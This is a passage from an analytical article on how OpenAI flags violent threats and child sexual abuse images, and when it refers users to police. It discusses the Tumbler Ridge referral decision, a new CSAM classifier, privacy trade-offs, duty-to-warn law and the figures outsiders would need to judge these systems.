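The second decision, whether to alert the Canadian police, divided the staff. About a dozen employees discussed doing so and management decided against it, according to The Decoder's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. A spokesperson told the newspaper that the activity did not meet OpenAI's threshold, which The Decoder quotes as a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

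In this case the software sent the account to human reviewers eight months before the killings, so a more accurate classifier would not have changed what happened in June 2025. The outcome depended on the referral threshold that staff applied after reading the conversations. O'Leary later wrote that a user may pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack, and that OpenAI would refer the same account under its newer criteria.

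OpenAI's system for spotting banned users who come back did fail to catch the attacker's second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public. O'Leary doesn't say when the attacker opened the account or what she used it for, so it is impossible to tell whether reading its conversations would have changed anything.

No one knows whether a referral would have prevented the attack, either. The police can check things a chatbot company can't, such as whether someone has access to guns. But they might have found no grounds to act in June, or they might have acted and then lost touch with her by February.

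Hindsight also makes the referral decision look easier than it was. If OpenAI had banned 500 accounts that summer for similar conversations and one of the 500 users had gone on to kill, a threshold low enough to refer that user would have sent the police all 500 names. That might well be worth doing, but the judgement depends on the actual number of such accounts, which OpenAI could count but hasn't published. It also depends on what the other users did next, which the company is unlikely to learn unless they appear in the news. These missing outcomes create a selective labels problem for the referral decision as well as for the classifier.

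Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to the town in April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town* (2026) reports that the province's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Families have sued OpenAI, and some of the lawsuits accuse executives of putting the company's image ahead of safety.

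### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI had already loosened its referral criteria when O'Leary wrote in February 2026. It had brought in experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement "several months" earlier to help refine them. She doesn't say whether anyone went back to the accounts OpenAI had banned under the older criteria. Rechecking those accounts would have been an easy way to find cases worth referring, since software and reviewers had already narrowed hundreds of millions of users to a short list.

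The letter promised a direct contact for the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds that the automated systems use to detect possible violence. Later changes mostly give OpenAI something to do besides banning a user or calling the police:

- **Trusted contacts.** Adults can name someone for OpenAI to alert if they seem at risk of self-harm. Particle.news' *OpenAI Rolls Out Trusted Contact Alerts for At-Risk ChatGPT Users* reports that trained reviewers aim to assess flagged cases in under an hour.
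- **Notices to parents.** OpenAI tells parents who have linked their account to their teenager's if it closes the teenager's account over violence, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.
- **Limits on answers.** In October OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, and would answer more cautiously if recent chats showed warning signs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026). It also planned to let ChatGPT end conversations that fixate on violence.
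- **Warnings and pauses.** In December OpenAI introduced warnings within chats and temporary account pauses to help prevent violence, working with a firm called Moonshot.

A mistaken warning does far less damage than a mistaken police visit, so the company can issue warnings on much weaker evidence. Pauses are harder to justify on a weak score. If software paused every account that the classifier flagged in the billion-conversation example, it would lock out up to a million harmless users to interrupt 990 dangerous conversations. Pausing only the accounts still flagged after the second model would lock out about 10,000 harmless users to interrupt 940. Automatic interventions can also replace human review. A reviewer who reads a conversation may notice that the user needs help or that someone is in danger, which a 24-hour pause won't reveal.

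### More than 200 referrals in three months

OpenAI announced on October 30, 2026 that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, or about two a day. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. It also didn't break the total down by country or type of threat, or say how many referrals led to arrests or charges.

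Outsiders can't tell from the figure how strict the threshold is without knowing how many conversations staff reviewed. Investigators referred half the cases if they looked closely at 400, but only one in 200 if they looked at 40,000. The looser criteria should have raised the number of referrals, but outsiders can't check this because OpenAI published no total for 2025.

OpenAI said its referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The authorities accused the farmer of telling ChatGPT over two months that he planned to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI gave information about him to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice, and the police arrested him. He was released on August 13 after 54 days in custody,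 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son.

His lawyer denies that he is guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he typed, without ChatGPT's replies. The replies can help show whether a user's sentence announces a plan, answers the chatbot's question or is part of a story written with the chatbot. OpenAI's reviewers are supposed to read the surrounding conversation for this reason.

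The Brazilian case also isn't one of the 200, because a man released on August 13 after 54 days must have gone into custody around June 20, before the third quarter began. The case is evidence that a referral can lead to an arrest, and possibly that one saved a child, but it doesn't show how the other referrals turned out.

### A classifier for images of child sexual abuse

Much better figures exist for images of child sexual abuse. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI released a classifier that looks for these images and announced it in *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*. The classifier is for new images, including AI-generated ones, whereas hash matching can find copies of images that investigators already know.

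OpenAI (2026) also published a model card, a document that describes a model's training, test results and weaknesses. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that other makers of such classifiers don't publish model cards. They argue that organisations need these test results to decide where to set thresholds and when to bring in human review.

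In a test on images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT, OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) adds that a flagged image was about twice as likely to show abuse. The second result follows from the first. If the number of abusive images stays the same and the number of flags falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of

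1 ÷ 0.52 ≈ 1.9

Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 200 were abusive. The new one flags 520, including the same 200, so precision rises from 20% to 38%. Reviewers now look at 320 harmless images instead of 800, a drop of 60%.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the actual precision of either tool. But precision can't exceed 100%, so if the new tool nearly doubled it, the old tool's precision was at most about 52%, and at least about 48% of the images it flagged were harmless.

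The new classifier could find "roughly the same number" of abusive images as the old one but different images. For example, it could find 20 that the old one missed and miss 20 that the old one found. The 20 it missed would be displaced cases, which the totals would not show. Comparing the two sets of flags would show how many there were.

Reviewers use the score to decide where to look. It estimates from an image's visual features how likely the image is to show abuse, but OpenAI says that a score can't establish on its own that an image is abusive and that an expert has to check. A separate signal indicates whether AI may have generated the image. According to AiSeek's *OpenAIの画像検出ツール、同程度の虐待画像を見つけつつ人手確認を48％削減* (2026), this signal helps staff choose which images to check first. For example, an organisation might start with likely photographs of real children, who may still be in danger.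 OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* describes a similar tool from Google that assigns each image a review priority.

OpenAI gives the classifier free to organisations it has vetted. These organisations must have a way to review flagged images and report them to NCMEC, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). ROOST provides free software for doing both. The review requirement makes a small company less likely to switch on the classifier and treat every flag as proof.

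The results may differ on services with a higher or lower share of abusive images. Among early users, reviewers at fal confirmed that 72% of the high-confidence flags were new abuse images, and at invideo AI, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures are hard to compare because fal's covers only high-confidence flags and invideo AI's counts bans instead of confirmed images, so the gap may have little to do with the classifier.

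The model card also includes tests on known abuse images, in which the main signal caught about 61.3% of those tagged as showing Black people and between 84.5% and 90.3% of those in the other racial groups. Where only images that score high enough go to human review, nobody reviews the missed images unless another tool or a user's report flags them, so a Black child is less likely to get help. Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with disclosing the gap and say it should investigate the causes. They note that nobody can tell whether rival classifiers do better.

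Companies are also working on what should happen after a conversation is flagged. AiSeek reports that the Tech Coalition, an industry group, recently published guidance commissioned by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on how to respond when signs of child sexual exploitation appear on AI systems.

### Privacy and people looking for help

Many people tell a chatbot things they have told nobody else. A woman the Pulitzer Center's article calls Sarah felt as if she were reading people's diaries for a living. In the billion-conversation example, reviewers would read about 10,000 harmless conversations a week to find 940 threats, and some of those harmless conversations would be intensely private.

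OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to users' information, work in secure systems and must keep what they see confidential. More accurate scores also protect privacy, since reviewers then open fewer harmless conversations. But people also read chats for reasons other than risk flags. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that these prompts can include sensitive personal information. More accurate risk scores would therefore do little to reassure users who object to strangers reading their chats.

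Fear that someone will read their chats could also stop people from asking for help. Over a million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide every week, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*. If 1% of them stopped because they feared someone would be sent to their home, that would be more than 10,000 people a week. Some would turn to a friend or a doctor instead, which might be better for them, and others would turn to nobody. The number of people this fear deters is unknown.

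OpenAI tried to reduce this problem by treating suicide risk differently from threats to others. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action* reports that, under the policy OpenAI announced in 2025, ChatGPT pointed suicidal users to professional help, and the company could refer only threats to other people to the police. Trusted-contact alerts follow the same principle, because users choose whether to have them and the alerts don't share the chat. The distinction helps less with people who are frightened by their own violent thoughts and want to talk about them. A classifier may flag them as threats, and they have good reason to keep quiet if they know that a reviewer might call the police.

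### False reports and a duty to warn

Reviewers will sometimes refer people to the police who meant no harm. If they refer 90% of the 940 real threats in the example and only 2% of the 10,000 harmless conversations, they will make 846 correct referrals and 200 mistaken ones, so almost one referral in five will be a mistake. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous, and someone may spend weeks in custody before being cleared. But a referral is only a tip, and the police can investigate before they arrest anyone. Most people would probably accept 200 mistaken tips to stop even a few dozen murders, though they might not if nearly all the "real" threats would never have been carried out.

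Many American states expect therapists to act if a patient seriously threatens someone, under a line of cases that began with *Tarasoff* in California in 1976. One reason to apply the same duty to chatbot companies is that they too may be the only ones who know about a threat. But a company's reviewer would find it harder to judge the threat than a therapist who has met the patient and can ask more questions, because the reviewer usually has only text from a stranger, who may be writing fiction.

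AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) notes that chatbot companies may learn of planned violence without a clear legal obligation to report it, and that dissent among OpenAI's staff may increase Congress's interest in proposals for AI safety reporting. The wiki says that social media, by contrast, has established reporting standards, and it cites Section 230. That contrast is doubtful, because Section 230 mostly shields platforms from liability for what their users post and doesn't require them to report threats.

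Under a duty to warn, a company that could be sued only for staying silent would have a strong incentive to refer doubtful cases to the police. Elected judges in Kentucky have a similar incentive to detain people, because they are blamed for releases that go wrong but seldom for needless detentions. Companies' referrals would give the police the same flood of false alarms that reviewers face now. A duty that applied only to threats the company knew about could instead reduce referrals, because a company could avoid the duty by not looking for threats.

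A narrower law might require a referral only when a reviewer concludes that a threat is credible and imminent, and protect companies that make an honest mistake about whether to refer a case. This would limit needless reports, but it would not have required OpenAI to refer the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025, because OpenAI had concluded that the account didn't meet that standard.

Courts can sometimes protect a third party without involving reviewers or a general duty, but only if that person already knows they are in danger. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her, and a California judge ordered the company to keep his account suspended for several weeks. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had suspended the account the day before the lawsuit,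 when it was first informed of the situation.

### The figures outsiders would need

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months, starting in early 2027 with the second half of 2026. Rijo notes that the company hasn't said which figures it will contain. To judge how the scores change human review, outsiders would need at least these, for each kind of harm:

- the number of conversations and accounts that software scanned, and the number it flagged at each stage
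- the number that people read, and how long the flagged conversations waited
- what reviewers decided, including how many flags they dismissed and how many users they warned, banned or referred
- the number of referrals by country, and what the police found
- how often a second reviewer disagreed with the first, and how often an appeal succeeded
- error rates by language, age group and type of conversation
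- which conversations an older model or threshold would have sent to reviewers in the same week, so that displaced cases become visible.

Readers also need the same figures for earlier periods to tell whether anything has improved. DT Next's *Moral hazard* criticized OpenAI for leaving these out in 2025, when it published estimates of how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking or psychosis.

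Recall would be the hardest figure to produce. Tax offices can estimate what they miss by auditing random returns, but real threats are too rare for that method to work. In the example, the classifier misses 10 threats among nearly a billion unflagged conversations. If staff read a million of those at random, they would have about a one in 100 chance of finding a single threat, and they would invade many users' privacy.

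The second stage is easier to check. It correctly rejects about 990,000 harmless conversations but also wrongly rejects about 50 threats, so reading 20,000 of its rejections at random would find about one threat. Reading mostly the rejections that scored just below the threshold should find more for the same effort.

A company could also work backwards from attacks that did happen. Whenever the police charge someone with serious violence and find that the person used a chatbot, the company could record whether its software had flagged the account, whether anyone had read the conversations and whether staff had made a referral. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the software had flagged the account and someone had read the conversations, but staff had not made a referral. The numbers would be small and would leave out attacks that a referral prevented, but they would show at which step the process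 most often stopped.
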